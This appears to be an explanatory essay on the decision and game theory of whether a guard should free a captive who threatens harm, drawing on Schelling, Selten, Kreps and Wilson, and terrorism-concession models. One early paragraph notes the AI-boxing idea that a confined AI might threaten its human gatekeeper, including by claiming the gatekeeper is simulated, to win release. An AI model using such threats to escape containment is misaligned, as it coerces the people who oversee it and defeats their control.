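# Whether a Guard Should Ever Release a Captive Under Threat

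## The guard's choice: threats, offers and commitments

Whether a guard should ever release a captive under threat is a problem in decision theory, the study of how people should choose given what they want and believe, and in game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The guard is whoever has the power to let the captive go. The captive wants to be free but cannot simply break out, so they try to make release the guard's better option by threatening harm or promising a benefit. Prison wardens and governments have faced such demands. Giving in can be less bad than the threatened harm, but a guard whom everyone expects to give in will probably face such demands more often.

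Suppose a prisoner has seized an officer, barricaded himself in a workshop, and told the warden he will stab the officer at noon unless she opens the gate. The warden is the guard, because only she can open the gate, and the prisoner is the captive. The officer is a hostage and has no decision to make. *Hostage Situation Management* (1996), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, bars negotiators in US federal prisons from bargaining over such a prisoner's release. (It calls inmates who hold hostages "captors".) Could it be rational for the warden to open the gate?

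Writers on artificial intelligence ask the same question about a powerful AI system that its makers have cut off from the world, except for a limited channel to a human gatekeeper who could release it. *AI Boxing*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, lists threats among the ways the system might get free. One such threat relies on the suggestion that the gatekeeper is probably a simulation.

### Threats, warnings and offers

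A threat is a declared intention to harm the guard unless the guard complies, where the harm would serve the captive only by winning compliance. The stabbing fits this definition because it would bring the prisoner nothing except a longer sentence, and he announces it only because the announcement may open the gate. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) makes this feature central to his definition of a threat, in which the threatener says he will do something if a certain event occurs, though he would plainly prefer not to do it if the event did occur. The noon deadline is also part of the threat. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014) points out in *National Security Strategy* that a threat meant to make someone act needs a time limit, or the other side will stall, while a threat meant to stop someone from acting can stand indefinitely.

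Schelling distinguished a threat from a warning, in which the speaker says what he would have reason to do anyway. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, but if he says that he will shoot, he is making a threat. If the prisoner in the workshop believed that the officers meant to kill him, he would be giving a warning by saying that he would fight any who broke down the door. Scott Anderson draws the line slightly differently in *On the Immorality of Threatening*. For him, a warning reports a situation that exists independently of the report, such as a third person's plan to beat up the listener, whereas a threat creates the situation it describes.

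The line between a threat and a warning is not always sharp. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 essay of that name, discusses several versions of a case in which an employer tells his workers that he will close the business if they vote for a union. If he would rather stay open but commits himself to closing in order to sway the vote, he is making a threat. If he would close anyway if they voted for a union, and speaks only to inform them, he is giving a warning. In the disputed version, he would close anyway but tells them in order to sway the vote. By the definition of a threat given above, this is still a warning, because closing would serve him whether or not the announcement changed anyone's mind. The difference matters to a guard because a reputation for stubbornness may discourage people from threatening her, but it does not prevent harms that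 they had their own reasons to inflict.

An offer is a declared intention to benefit the guard for complying, and refusing it leaves the guard no worse off. The prisoner might let the officer go and then propose to reveal where other inmates have hidden weapons, in return for his freedom. If the warden declines, she is where she was before. According to Kiener's *Coercion*, a threat proposes to make people worse off if they do not comply, while an offer proposes to make them better off if they do. The same words can express either: "Your money or your life" is a threat from a robber, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion notes that it could be an offer from a drug company to a patient. The difference depends on how refusal would leave the person compared with some baseline, and philosophers disagree over whether that baseline is what would normally happen or what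 ought to happen.

Most threats also include a promise. If the warden expects the prisoner to stab the officer even after she opens the gate, she has no reason to open it, so the prisoner must convince her that he will spare the officer if she does. As Slantchev observes, a threat burdens the person who makes it only when it fails, while a promise does so only when it succeeds. A captive whose threat works therefore gives up little, which largely explains why captives make threats.

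### Credible threats and commitments

A threat is credible if its maker would carry it out if refused. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagined a man who knocks at a door and says that he will stab himself on the porch unless the householder gives him $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, because the householder knows that a sane man would not do it. But the eyes are only evidence, and he might be acting. A guard can likewise believe a captive's bluff or dismiss a threat that the captive would carry out. The worked example below assumes instead that each side knows what the other would do.

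Most people who make threats are not mad, and they usually make their threats credible through commitment, which means removing or penalising some of their own later options so that others can rely on what they will do. The time lock on a bank vault is one of Schelling's examples. A clerk who cannot open the vault before morning cannot give in to a robber at night, and a robber who knows about the lock has no reason to threaten the clerk. Commitment works just as well for the person making the threat. The prisoner could swear in front of the whole cell block that he will use the knife, so that he would lose the other inmates' protection if he backed down. Schelling also includes handing the decision to someone who has his own motive for going through with it, and making it physically impossible to turn back, like a driver going too fast to stop.

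Each of these steps makes the person stronger by reducing their options, a result Schelling called a paradox. Slantchev adds that the step must be observable and irreversible. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a device that will poison the atmosphere after any nuclear attack, but the device cannot deter the Americans because the Soviets have not told them about it.

Slantchev also works out what a commitment can be worth. Two states in a crisis each choose whether to escalate. If both do, each loses 5. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If neither does, nothing changes. When neither state can bind itself and each tries to keep the other guessing, each escalates one time in five and loses 0.2 on average. But if one state first destroys its own means of backing down, in full view of the other, the other will lose 5 if it escalates and 1 if it doesn't, so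 it backs down. The committed state then gains 1 for certain, instead of losing 0.2 on average.

### A worked example

We can give each outcome in the prison scene a number for how good or bad it is for the person concerned, with life before any threat set at 0.

| Outcome | Guard | Captive |
|---|---|---|
| The captive makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| The guard releases the captive | -40 | +10 |
| The guard refuses and the captive drops the threat | 0 | 0 |
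| The guard refuses and the captive carries out the harm | -100 | -5 |

The -40 stands for the harm this one escape does to the warden and the public she answers to, including any crimes the prisoner commits while at large. The -100 stands for the officer's death. Freedom is worth only 10 to the prisoner, perhaps because he expects the police to catch him soon, and the -5 is the extra punishment he would get for the stabbing.

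The standard way to solve such a problem is backward induction. One starts with the last possible decision, works out what that person would do, and then moves back one decision at a time, taking the later choices as settled. Here the captive decides last, after the guard has refused to release him. Carrying out the harm gives him -5 and dropping the threat gives him 0, so he drops it. The guard can foresee this, so she compares -40 for releasing him with 0 for refusing, and she refuses. The captive can foresee her refusal too. He gets 0 whether he threatens or keeps quiet, so he gains nothing by threatening, though he may still do it.

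Backward induction can rule out a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of plans where neither player could do better by changing only their own. Suppose that the captive plans to stab the officer if refused and the guard plans to release him. This is a Nash equilibrium because the guard would get -100 instead of -40 if she refused, and the captive is already getting his best result. But it is an equilibrium only because her release means he never has to carry out his threat. If she refused, he would not stab the officer. *Backward Induction and Subgame Perfection*, a set of lecture notes from Ohio State University, describes a small game with the same flaw. The first player can stop, which gives her 1 and the second player 2, or pass the move to the second player, who then picks either 0 for both or 2 for the first player and 1 for herself. The second player wants the first to believe that she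 would pick 0 for both, but if she got the move, she would pick the other option because it gives her 1 instead of 0.

If the captive commits himself before the guard decides, and she sees him do it, he no longer has a choice to make after a refusal, which leads straight to the stabbing. The guard gets -40 if she releases him and -100 if she refuses, so she opens the gate and the captive gets 10. The stabbing would hurt him too, but that doesn't affect her choice. Schelling disagreed with earlier game theorists who had held that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the target more than the threatener. If the target believes the commitment, all that matters is which of the two remaining outcomes the target prefers. Even if the captive's loss from the stabbing were 500 instead of 5, the guard would still release him, so he would never incur it.

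The result reverses again if the guard commits first. Suppose she has made herself unable to release the captive, and he knows it. If he commits to the threat anyway, she refuses, he carries it out, and he gets -5. If he makes no threat, he gets 0. So he makes no binding threat, and she also gets 0, which is 40 better than she does against a captive who commits first. Schelling insisted that the time to show obstinacy is before the other side has committed itself; afterwards, it can only bring on the harm.

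Commitments are rarely absolute, and Schelling showed how to treat them as penalties of a definite size. The captive loses 5 by carrying out the threat, so a penalty of more than 5 for backing down is enough to hold him to it. If he is certain to act, the guard is better off by 60 if she gives in, so only a penalty of more than 60 for opening the gate will keep it shut. With these numbers, the captive needs a much smaller penalty to commit himself than the guard does, though a prison service may have means of binding itself that a man in a barricaded workshop does not.

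### Two theories of rational choice

Causal decision theory offers one answer to what a guard should do when she faces a committed captive and has made no commitment of her own. It holds that one should choose the act whose effects, from now on, are best. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if the prediction was that you would take only that box, and nothing if it was that you would also take an open box holding $1,000. The causal theorist takes both boxes, since the choice cannot change what is already inside. By the same reasoning, the warden cannot undo the prisoner's commitment, so she should take -40 over -100. She could still prepare in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that, on this view, it can be rational to cultivate a disposition beforehand even though the act it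 leads to is irrational when the time comes.

Under functional decision theory, an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) introduces the idea with two people who reason in exactly the same way and must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get $1,000,000 each, if both defect they get $1,000 each, and a lone defector gets $1,001,000 while the other gets nothing. Causal reasoners defect, because neither can affect the other's choice. A functional reasoner cooperates, because her twin will reach the same conclusion she does. She also takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. In the prison, a captive who decides whether to threaten by working out how the warden will respond has, in effect, already consulted the warden's reasoning. If that reasoning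 ends in refusal, he would have foreseen it and probably kept quiet. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that such agents resist extortion without binding themselves in advance. The argument depends heavily on whether the captive actually made that prediction.

There are four main answers to the warden's question. The first is to give in whenever the threatened harm is greater than the harm from release, such as 100 against 40. The second is never to give in, either because the guard has committed to a rule or because her way of reasoning leads her to refuse without one. The third is a compromise, in which she gives in with a probability low enough that the captive does not gain by threatening. The fourth is that some releases may not count as giving in, if the captive offers a fair trade for his freedom or already has a claim to it.

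## The case for giving in once the threat has been made

A guard who gives in can defend herself with the causal theorist's argument. Perhaps the prisoner in the workshop would never have threatened a tougher guard, but he has threatened this one, and nothing she does now can change that. She can now only choose between losing 40 by giving in and losing 100 by refusing.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same case on a smaller scale in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and you can keep it quiet by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse. He grants that blackmailers will make fewer demands of people who are known to refuse, but he doesn't see how this bears on the choice: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that he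 cannot prove his view from premises that both sides would accept.

Schwarz assumes that the blackmailer predicts people's responses very well but not perfectly, so even a person who always refuses may receive a demand. He also assumes that you are certain never to be in a similar position again, so paying cannot encourage anyone else. A warden can seldom be certain of that, and the main objection to giving in is based on that uncertainty.

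The argument can hold even though the prisoner may be bluffing, or may stab the officer even after the gate opens. Release is a loss of 40 and the officer's death a loss of 100, so the warden should open the gate only if that lowers the chance of death by more than 40 percentage points. If she estimates a 70% chance of death after a refusal and 10% after release, she should open it. If she estimates 50% and 20%, she should keep it shut. *Calculating Terror* (Laster, 2013), a thesis on hostage-taking, includes terrorists who kill their hostages whether or not the government concedes. Even the government that Laster calls weak, which would bargain with an ordinary kidnapper, refuses to concede to these terrorists because it would gain nothing.

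When the captive keeps his word, giving in leaves both sides better off than carrying out the threat would. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares this to bargaining over the gains from trade, since the two sides are in effect negotiating how much the target will give up to avoid the harm. The economist Reinhard Selten worked out that amount for a kidnapping.

### Selten's kidnapping model

In the model that Selten (1976) presented in *A simple game model of kidnapping*, a family has the guard's problem, since it must decide whether to give in. The kidnapper makes the threat, and he wants money instead of his freedom. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, restate the game before extending it. It goes as follows:

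1. The kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage. If he doesn't, both sides get 0.
2. If he does, he demands a ransom D.
3. The family offers an amount C, which can be anything from 0 to D.
4. The kidnapper may kill the hostage in anger at a low offer. The chance of this is a(1 - C/D), where a is a number between 0 and 1.
5. If he keeps his temper, he chooses between taking C and releasing the hostage, and killing the hostage anyway.
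6. The police catch him with probability q, whatever he has done.

If the kidnapper releases the hostage and escapes, he gains the ransom, C, and the family loses it. If the police catch him after he releases the hostage, he loses X and the family gets the ransom back, so it loses nothing. If the hostage dies, the family loses W, and the kidnapper loses Y if he escapes or Z if he is caught, where Z is at least as large as X.

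As in the prison example, solving the game starts from the end. At step 5, release gives the kidnapper (1 - q)C - qX on average, and killing gives him -(1 - q)Y - qZ. Release is always better for him, because killing brings him neither a ransom nor a lighter punishment. A calm kidnapper therefore never kills, and a family that knew the kidnapper was calm could offer nothing and still get the hostage back.

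This is why Selten added the anger at step 4. The kidnapper kills with probability a if the family offers nothing, half that if it offers half the demand, and zero if it pays in full. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, had already listed being irrational, or appearing to be, among the ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the person who made it.

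Now take the family's choice at step 3. Suppose that it has offered almost the whole ransom and is deciding whether to add the last dollar. The dollar really costs it only 1 - q, since the police may recover the money. In return, the dollar lowers the chance of a killing by a/D. Each killing avoided saves the family W, but it then has to pay the ransom, which costs (1 - q)D on average. The last dollar is therefore worth adding as long as

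(a/D) × (W - (1 - q)D) ≥ 1 - q,

which rearranges to

D ≤ aW/((1 + a)(1 - q)).

The family pays any demand up to aW/((1 + a)(1 - q)) in full. Above this limit, the more the kidnapper asks, the less the family offers, and once the demand reaches aW/((1 - a)(1 - q)), it offers nothing. The kidnapper does best by demanding exactly the limit.

Let a be 0.5, W be 90 and q be 0.25. The demand is then 45/1.125, or 40. The family's options look like this:

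| Offer against a demand of 40 | Chance that the kidnapper kills the hostage | Family's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45 |
| 20 | 25% | 33.75 |
| 40 | 0% | 30 |

Paying the full 40 costs the family 30 on average, because it has a one in four chance of getting the money back. Offering nothing would cost it 15 more. If the kidnapper demanded 60 instead, the family would offer only 30, and there would be a 25% chance that he killed the hostage and got nothing. His average takings would fall from 30 to about 17, not counting any punishment.

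The kidnapper takes a captive if the ransom he expects to keep is greater than his expected punishment. The expected ransom is (1 - q)D, which equals aW/(1 + a), and the expected punishment is qX, so he goes ahead if aW/(1 + a) is greater than qX. With the numbers above, 30 must be greater than 0.25X, so he kidnaps if the punishment if he is caught, X, is less than 120.

The family in this model pays because that is its best option once the kidnapper has the hostage, and nobody dies. But the kidnapper chose the demand by working out what the family would pay, and he took the hostage only because he expected it to pay enough. A worse temper also lets him demand more. He could demand only 24 if a were 0.25, but about 53 if it were 0.8. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025), which models criminals who infect a victim's computers and demand payment, likewise notes that an attacker who seems irrationally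 aggressive and rejects every counteroffer can make the threat more credible and may get a higher ransom. Even so, it is not in the attacker's interest to ask for more than the victim can afford.

Selten's formula also assumes that full payment makes the hostage completely safe. Iqbal and colleagues suggest adding a constant to the chance of a killing, so that some danger remains even if the family pays in full. They also note that the model leaves out the kidnapper's preparation costs and the strain that any negotiation puts on the family.

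### How the chance of capture affects the ransom

In Selten's model, better policing prevents some kidnappings but raises the ransom in those that still happen. If q rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the demand rises from 40 to 60. The family now recovers its money half the time, so a ransom of 60 costs it 30 on average, the same as a ransom of 40 did before. The kidnapper's average takings also stay at 30, but he faces punishment twice as often. He will therefore go ahead only if getting caught would cost him less than 60, where before the limit was 120.

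Iqbal and colleagues extend the model to let the police try harder after a killing. They replace q with two probabilities of capture, q0 if the kidnapper releases the hostage and q1 if he kills the hostage. If he kills the hostage, the family loses W1 if he escapes and a smaller amount, W2, if the police catch him. In the formula for the demand, q0 replaces q, and the family's average loss from a killing, (1 - q1)W1 + q1W2, replaces W.

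Suppose that W1 is 99, W2 is 63, and both chances of capture are 0.25. The average loss from a killing is then 90, as before, and the kidnapper demands 40. If the police raise q1 to 0.75 and leave q0 alone, the average loss falls to 72 and the demand to 32. The family is slightly less afraid of a killing, because the killer would probably not get away with it, and it has no better chance of recovering a ransom, so it will pay less. The kidnapper's average takings fall from 30 to 24, which makes kidnapping less attractive too. (At one point Iqbal and colleagues write that a higher q1 raises the demand, but their formula gives a lower one whenever W1 is larger than W2, and their conclusion agrees with the formula.)

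They therefore advise the police to spend any extra resources on catching kidnappers who kill. If the police were more likely to catch a kidnapper who had released his hostage than one who had killed, perhaps because the hostage could identify him, even a calm kidnapper might prefer to kill.

### Whether giving in leads to more threats

The main objection to giving in is that it invites more threats. In Selten's model, the game ends after the family pays, but other kidnappers may hear about the payment. Selten also built a dynamic version in which the number of kidnappings depends on how many profitable opportunities there are and how likely people are to notice them. *Kidnap Insurance and its Impact on Kidnapping Outcomes* analyses a similar trade-off. Insurance lets families buy back hostages from kidnappers who are more willing to kill, which may save lives, but only if it doesn't increase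 kidnapping too much.

A causal reasoner can accept all this. Later threats are effects of what the guard does now, so she should count them. In the prison example, refusing leaves the warden 60 worse off than releasing the prisoner. Each time refusing stops another prisoner from making a threat she would have given in to, she avoids a loss of 40. Stopping one such threat is not enough to justify refusing, but stopping two is, because she then avoids a loss of 80. She should refuse if she expects this to prevent more than one and a half later releases on average.

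She may also care less about later threats than about the current one, perhaps because she will soon retire. Suppose she gives each threat 60% of the weight of the one before it. Even if refusing now would prevent an endless series of later releases, preventing them would be worth 40 × (0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + ...), or exactly 60. If she gives later threats any less weight than that, she should give in no matter how many would follow.

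This reply greatly narrows the causal case for giving in. The warden should give in when the threat is a one-off, when nobody will learn what she did, or when her choice won't affect what later captives do. But the reply assumes that refusing can deter later captives, and an argument of Selten's casts doubt on that.

### The chain-store paradox

Selten's argument concerns a chain store with branches in several towns. In one town after another, a potential rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If one does, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both firms. Intuitively, the chain should fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest.

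The warden's problem has the same structure if 20 prisoners each get one chance to threaten her and everyone knows there will be exactly 20. Each prisoner sees how she treated the earlier ones, then either commits to a threat or keeps quiet. Opening the gate corresponds to sharing the market, and refusing, after which the prisoner carries out the harm, corresponds to the price war.

No prisoner comes after the twentieth, so the warden gains nothing by looking tough with him. She releases him because losing 40 is better than losing 100, and he makes the threat because he knows this. With the nineteenth, the warden might accept an extra loss of 60 to deter the twentieth, but the twentieth will threaten her whatever she does, so she releases the nineteenth as well. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth and so on back to the first. All 20 prisoners make threats, and she releases them all,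 losing 800 in total.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that even a long record of fighting would not change this argument. If the warden had somehow refused the first ten prisoners, the eleventh would still work backwards from the twentieth and conclude that she will release him. Each of the ten refusals would have left her 60 worse off than a release, without preventing any later threats.

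The causal reasoner's reply therefore fails if there is a known last threat and everyone reasons this way. Each time, the warden correctly decides that giving in is better for her than refusing, but she ends up 800 worse off than a warden whom nobody expected to give in. A rule fixed in advance might have prevented this loss.

The argument depends on everyone knowing in advance which threat will be the last. If the threats could go on for ever, refusal can be rational, as Milgrom and Roberts show, although many other patterns of behaviour are possible too. The same holds if there is always a high enough chance of another threat. With the warden's numbers, that chance must be above 60%, for the same reason as the discount above, and later prisoners must take a single release as proof that she will always give in.

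In 1981, Rosenthal suggested another way out of the paradox. In a game like this, where nothing is hidden, each player should assign probabilities to all the later moves and then choose the best act, as if facing a one-player decision. This is close to what the causal reasoner was doing when she counted the releases that refusal might prevent. If the warden thinks that what she did to the last prisoner is likely to deter others, she can refuse for that reason, whatever the backward argument implies. But the approach does not explain where her probabilities should come from.

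### How a little doubt can make refusal pay

The more influential answer came in 1982, from Milgrom and Roberts and from Kreps and Wilson in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*. Both pairs kept the known last round but dropped the assumption that everyone is certain about the chain store's motives. In the prison, this means that the prisoners think there is a small chance that the warden is tough, so that she would prefer to refuse even if the officer died as a result. She might be too proud to give in, or, like the strong government in Laster's model, she might face political damage from giving in that outweighs the harm from refusing.

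An ordinary warden can then benefit by behaving as a tough one would. If she releases a prisoner, everyone learns that she is ordinary, and every later prisoner will threaten her. If she refuses, they still can't tell which kind she is. Early in a long series, keeping them uncertain is worth far more to her than the 60 she loses by refusing. The prisoners can work this out, so the early ones don't threaten her, and she rarely has to refuse anyone.

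Kreps and Wilson work through an example of this process. The prisoners start out thinking that there is a one in ten chance that the warden is tough, and each will make a threat unless he thinks refusal is more likely than release. Kreps and Wilson also assume that the warden gains more from preventing one threat than she loses by refusing one. While four or more prisoners remain, none makes a threat. When three remain, the next one does. An ordinary warden refuses him with a probability of one third, so the overall chance of refusal, including the chance that she is tough, is 40%. If she releases him, the last two prisoners will both make threats and she will release them too. If she refuses, the chance that she is tough rises from 10% to 25%, because a tough warden would certainly have refused and an ordinary one probably would not have.

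In a longer series, even a much smaller chance that the warden is tough is enough. With the same kind of prisoner, a chance of one in a thousand prevents all threats as long as more than ten prisoners remain.

The warden in the running example is in a weaker position, because she loses 60 by refusing and saves only 40 by preventing a threat. Kreps and Wilson say that the early prisoners still stay quiet in such a case if the series is long enough, although play near the end is more complicated. Her prisoners are also bolder. Each gains 10 from release and loses 5 from refusal, so he will make a threat unless he thinks the chance of refusal is above two thirds. Each time she refuses a threat, the chance that she is tough grows by a factor of at least one and a half. If that chance starts at one in a thousand, 17 refusals would bring it above 98%, and nobody would try again. She would therefore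 never have to refuse more than 17 threats, however long the series.

Every prisoner could know that the warden is ordinary and still have a reason to keep quiet, an observation that Kreps and Wilson credit to Paul Milgrom. If the prisoners aren't sure that the others know she is ordinary, she might refuse one of them in order to impress the rest. Selten's backward argument works only if her motives are common knowledge, but people's motives rarely are, because everyone would have to know them, know that everyone else knows them, and so on.

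These results give the causal reasoner a good reason to refuse early in a series, but they depend heavily on what captives believe. Kreps and Wilson admit that small changes in those beliefs greatly alter how people play the game, and they suspect that a clever enough choice of the initial doubt could produce almost any result. A single release also destroys this kind of reputation, and Kreps and Wilson think this fragility is partly why it is worth protecting.

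Later work describes other ways to lose a reputation. In *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (2026), news about what the chain store is really like arrives in every round. This news erodes any reputation the store builds, so the store has less reason to build one, and some rivals may keep entering even if the series is very long and the store is very patient. A warden would have the same trouble if captives kept learning of the warden's private doubts. *Replacement and Reputation* (2025) cites a 2004 result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson that opponents who see a player's actions only imperfectly still learn, in the long run, what kind of player they are facing. Other models it cites avoid this by letting the player's character change over time or by giving the opponents short memories. Replacing the warden every few years may therefore make it easier for a prison to keep its captives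 unsure what kind of warden they are facing.

The guard may have doubts about the captive too. So far each captive has made at most one threat, but a gang or a terrorist group may come back many times, and it may be undeterrable, making threats and carrying them out whatever the guard's policy. Kreps and Wilson found that this turns the contest into a game of chicken. An ordinary guard refuses in order to look tough, an ordinary group keeps making threats in order to look undeterrable, and each hopes the other will give up first. Each has only a small chance of giving up in any round, and both may suffer heavy losses before the contest ends.

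With the running example's numbers, the group has the advantage in such a contest. The guard loses an extra 60 each time she refuses, in the hope of saving 40 on each later threat, while the group loses 5 on each failed threat in the hope of gaining 10 from each later one. In the version of the game that Kreps and Wilson solve exactly, the two sides are evenly matched when the chance that the group is undeterrable equals the cube of the chance that the guard is tough. So if the group thinks there is a one in ten chance that the guard is tough, it matches her if she thinks there is even a one in a thousand chance that it is undeterrable. If she becomes certain that the group is undeterrable, refusing can no longer deter it, and a causal reasoner would go back to comparing a loss of 40 with a loss of 100, unless other captives were watching.

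## The case for a rule against release, fixed in advance

The warden who lost 800 to a series of 20 prisoners would have lost nothing if she had been unable to open the gate and every prisoner had known it. She would not have needed a reputation, and it would not have mattered that everyone knew which prisoner came last. A guard who fixes a rule against release in advance is trying to put herself in that position.

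### How a guard gains by giving up a power

Schelling illustrates the idea with a man who wants to buy a house for $16,000. The seller knows it is worth $20,000 to him, and so has no reason to believe him if he says he will go no higher. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

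The bet is useless unless the other side knows about it. A warden who secretly made herself unable to open the gate would face the same threats as any other warden, and would lose 100 instead of 40.

The commitment must also be hard to undo. The seller could offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third person with nothing. The bet would then only have moved the bargaining to someone else. A warden who needs the governor's permission to release a prisoner has the same problem, because the prisoner can tell her to call the governor.

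Finally, the other side must learn of the commitment before making its own. Suppose the buyer commits by letter to pay no more than $16,000, while the seller commits by letter to take no less than $19,000. If the letters cross in the post, there is no sale. A warden faces the same problem if the prisoner commits to a threat before learning of the warden's rule.

Schelling adds that a commitment to a principle is more convincing than a commitment to a number. Someone who insists on $2.07½ will struggle to explain why $2.02¼ is unacceptable. For the same reason, "no releases" is easier to defend than "no releases for fewer than three hostages."

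Some everyday rules protect people from threats in this way. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying the driver cannot control the alarm and lock. He also mentions police officers who write traffic tickets on numbered forms they cannot erase, so that a driver gains nothing by threatening an officer who has already written down the licence number. He also raises the idea of a law that would confine a kidnap victim's friends and relatives so that the kidnapper would have nobody to ask for a ransom, though he calls this perhaps impractical.

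Governments have particular trouble binding themselves because they can usually go back on what they have announced. According to *The Dilemma of Government Responsiveness* (1988), this ability to change direction under new pressure gives others reason to doubt a government's threats and promises.

### Why a good intention is not enough

A warden who merely resolves to refuse faces the problem of time inconsistency: the best plan made beforehand is no longer the best act when the moment comes. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate this with a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, and nobody would if people were sure that it would never build dams and levees to protect them. But once the houses are there, protecting them is best. People know this, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the dams and levees.

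The warden's version needs only a little algebra. Let r be the probability that she releases a prisoner who has committed himself to a threat. Once he has made the threat, her average loss is 100 - 60r, so she does better the more willing she is to release him. Beforehand, her average loss is

T × (100 - 60r),

where T is the probability that he makes the threat at all. T depends on what he expects her to do. If he wants only his freedom, T is 1 when he is sure that she will release him and 0 when he is sure that she won't. Always giving in therefore costs her 40, and never giving in costs her nothing. But by the time she has to choose, he has already made the threat, and she can no longer affect T.

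Kydland and Prescott derive the general result for a policy set over two periods. The best plan accounts for how the later policy changes people's earlier decisions and how much those decisions matter. A policymaker who waits and then does what is best at that point ignores both. The two approaches agree only if the later policy doesn't affect the earlier decisions, or if those decisions don't affect the result. The first condition holds for an undeterrable captive, who makes his threat whatever he expects the guard to do.

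A guard can make this mistake even if she considers the whole future at every step, as Kydland and Prescott's policymaker does. If she reasons causally, she can count the later threats that a refusal might prevent, but not the threat in front of her, which she could have prevented only if the captive had expected her to refuse. The argument holds even if captives cannot predict her perfectly, as long as they have some idea of how she will respond.

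Mankiw (2006) applies the argument to hostage-taking in *Time Inconsistency*. He concludes that if terrorists are rational, they will take and kill fewer hostages when policymakers have committed to refusing than when policymakers remain free to decide.

### Lapan and Sandler's model

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to bind itself like this. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, summarise the model, which has three steps:

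1. The government decides how much to spend on security. The more it spends, the more likely an attempt to seize hostages is to fail.
2. The terrorists estimate their chances of seizing hostages and of winning concessions. They attack if they expect to gain on average.
3. If they seize hostages, the government either concedes or refuses.

The game can therefore end with no attack, a failed attack, a concession or a refusal.

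In the running example, let f be the chance that an attempt to seize an officer fails, and suppose that the prisoner loses 5 if it fails, the same as for a refusal. He gains 10 if he seizes the officer and wins his release, which has probability r(1 - f), and he loses 5 otherwise. On average he gets 15r(1 - f) - 5, so he will make the attempt only if r(1 - f) is greater than one third.

If staff foil half of all attempts, a captive has reason to try only if he thinks the chance of release after a successful attempt is above two thirds. If they foil more than two thirds, he has no reason to try even against a guard who always gives in. If he is sure the guard will refuse, he has no reason to try however poor the security is. A pledge that captives believe can therefore save the guard a great deal of money on security.

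Sandler and Arce list the conditions under which such a pledge stops hostage-taking. The terrorists must believe it, each side must know what the other stands to gain or lose, the terrorists must gain only from concessions, and the government must spend enough on security to prevent any successful seizure. In the prison example, the security condition matters only if one of the others fails.

One of them fails if the prisoner also wants publicity. Suppose a siege brings him fame worth 8, whatever the guard decides. He then gets 3 from a siege that ends in refusal and 18 from one that ends in release. Even if he is sure the guard will refuse, he will make the attempt unless staff foil more than three in eight attempts. If a foiled attempt brought him the same fame, neither the pledge nor better security would stop him.

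The pledge can also fail because the guard breaks it. In Lapan and Sandler's model, the government does not know in advance how much it will lose by refusing, since that depends on whom the terrorists seize. If the hostage is valuable enough, the government will prefer to concede despite its pledge, which makes the pledge time inconsistent.

Suppose the warden would lose her job for opening the gate, and she counts this as a loss of 70. Her total loss is now 110 if she releases the prisoner and 100 if she refuses, so she keeps to the rule. But if he seizes two officers, her loss from refusing rises to 200 and she opens the gate. A prisoner who knows this has a good reason to take two officers instead of one. The prison could set a penalty so high that she would never open the gate, but then she would refuse even if he held 50 people.

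Governments that firmly pledged never to concede to hostage-takers have broken the pledge or come close. Sandler and Arce cite the Reagan administration, which traded arms for three American hostages in 1985 and 1986, and Israel, which was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren terrorists had seized at Maalot in 1974. They suggest that a constitutional amendment or a severe punishment might make a government keep its pledge. In a later chapter (*Terrorism*, 2007), they count at least five unstated assumptions behind a policy of never conceding and find that these seldom hold in practice.

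### How many undeterrable captives a rule can bear

A guard can gain from a rule against release even if it does not stop every threat. Let e be the share of captives who will make threats despite the rule. If she never releases anyone, she loses 100 for each of these captives, or 100e per captive on average. If she always releases, every captive makes a threat and she loses 40 per captive. The rule is therefore better for her if e is below 0.4.

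| Share of captives who are undeterrable | Average loss if she never releases | Average loss if she always releases |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 40 |
| 10% | 10 | 40 |
| 40% | 40 | 40 |
| 60% | 60 | 40 |

In general, the break-even share is the harm done by a release divided by the harm threatened. If captives always seized two officers, the share would fall to 40/200, or 20%.

Most prisoners would never seize an officer, even if they were sure of release. The guard loses nothing to them under either policy, so e should be the undeterrable share of those who would threaten a guard who always gave in. Captives who have not heard of the rule, or do not believe it, add to her losses under the rule just as undeterrable ones do. If 10% of captives are undeterrable and another 35% think that she is bluffing, she loses 45 per captive under the rule and would do better to give in.

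The calculation also assumes that undeterrable captives spare the hostage in return for release, which the killers in Laster's model do not do. If every undeterrable captive were like them, releasing them would save nobody, and the rule would be better by 40 per captive regardless of how many were undeterrable.

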